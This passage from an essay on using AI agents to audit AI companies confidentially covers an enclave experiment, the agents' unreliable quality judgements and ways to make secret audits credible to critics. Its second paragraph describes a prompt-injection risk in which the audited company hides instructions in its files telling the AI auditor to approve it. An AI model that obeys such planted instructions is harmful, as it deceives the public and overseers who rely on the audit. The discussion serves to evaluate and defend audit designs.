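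It was less reliable on matters of judgement, such as whether the code was complete and of good quality. When Rowstron changed the paper but not the code, 18 of the 63 answers about the code's completeness, quality and cryptography changed too. Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes. He only simulated the enclave, and the agent sent what it read to a Google model outside it, so the test didn't provide the full secrecy he proposes.

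The company under audit could also hide instructions in its files telling the AI to approve them, though a human auditor would be very unlikely to obey such instructions. Rowstron's design can't prevent this attack. It keeps a signed record of everything the auditor read, which would preserve the evidence, but the record is private and someone would need a reason to demand it.

AI agents could therefore reduce the cost of an audit and the number of people who learn a company's secrets. They would add much less to the number of independent verifiers, because even models from different companies share many blind spots, as Kohli's panel of judges did. There is also a conflict of interest if the agent runs on a model made by the company under audit or its competitor.

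Unlike with human auditors, researchers could test the same AI agent on thousands of cases with planted faults before an audit and measure what it misses, alone and together with other agents. Until someone has done that for the relevant kind of audit, it is safer to treat all the AI agents in an audit as tools of the people who run them.

### Auditors whom the critics would believe

Two good auditors might find most of a company's faults but still convince few of its critics. As with elections, each group whose acceptance matters needs a verifier it trusts. A company's customers may accept a well-known auditing firm, and its insurers may want their own. People who fear AI companies are reckless may distrust anyone who used to work for one, and many experts on advanced AI own shares in these companies. Foreign governments may not accept auditors from the company's own country. At the end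 of 2025, all eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets shared standards for outside evaluators, were American or British.

A critic can't repeat a secret audit, so she has to rely on someone who has seen the evidence. METR has shown one way to make secrecy more acceptable. It read an unredacted version of a company's safety document and then said publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. The public still couldn't read the missing passages, but people no longer had only the company's word that those passages needed to stay secret.

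Critics could go further and nominate a member of the audit team. She would see the same evidence as the other auditors and accept the same confidentiality rules. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies publish a summary of each audit, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. If the critics' nominee also had to sign that statement, she could refuse to sign and so warn the public without revealing secrets.
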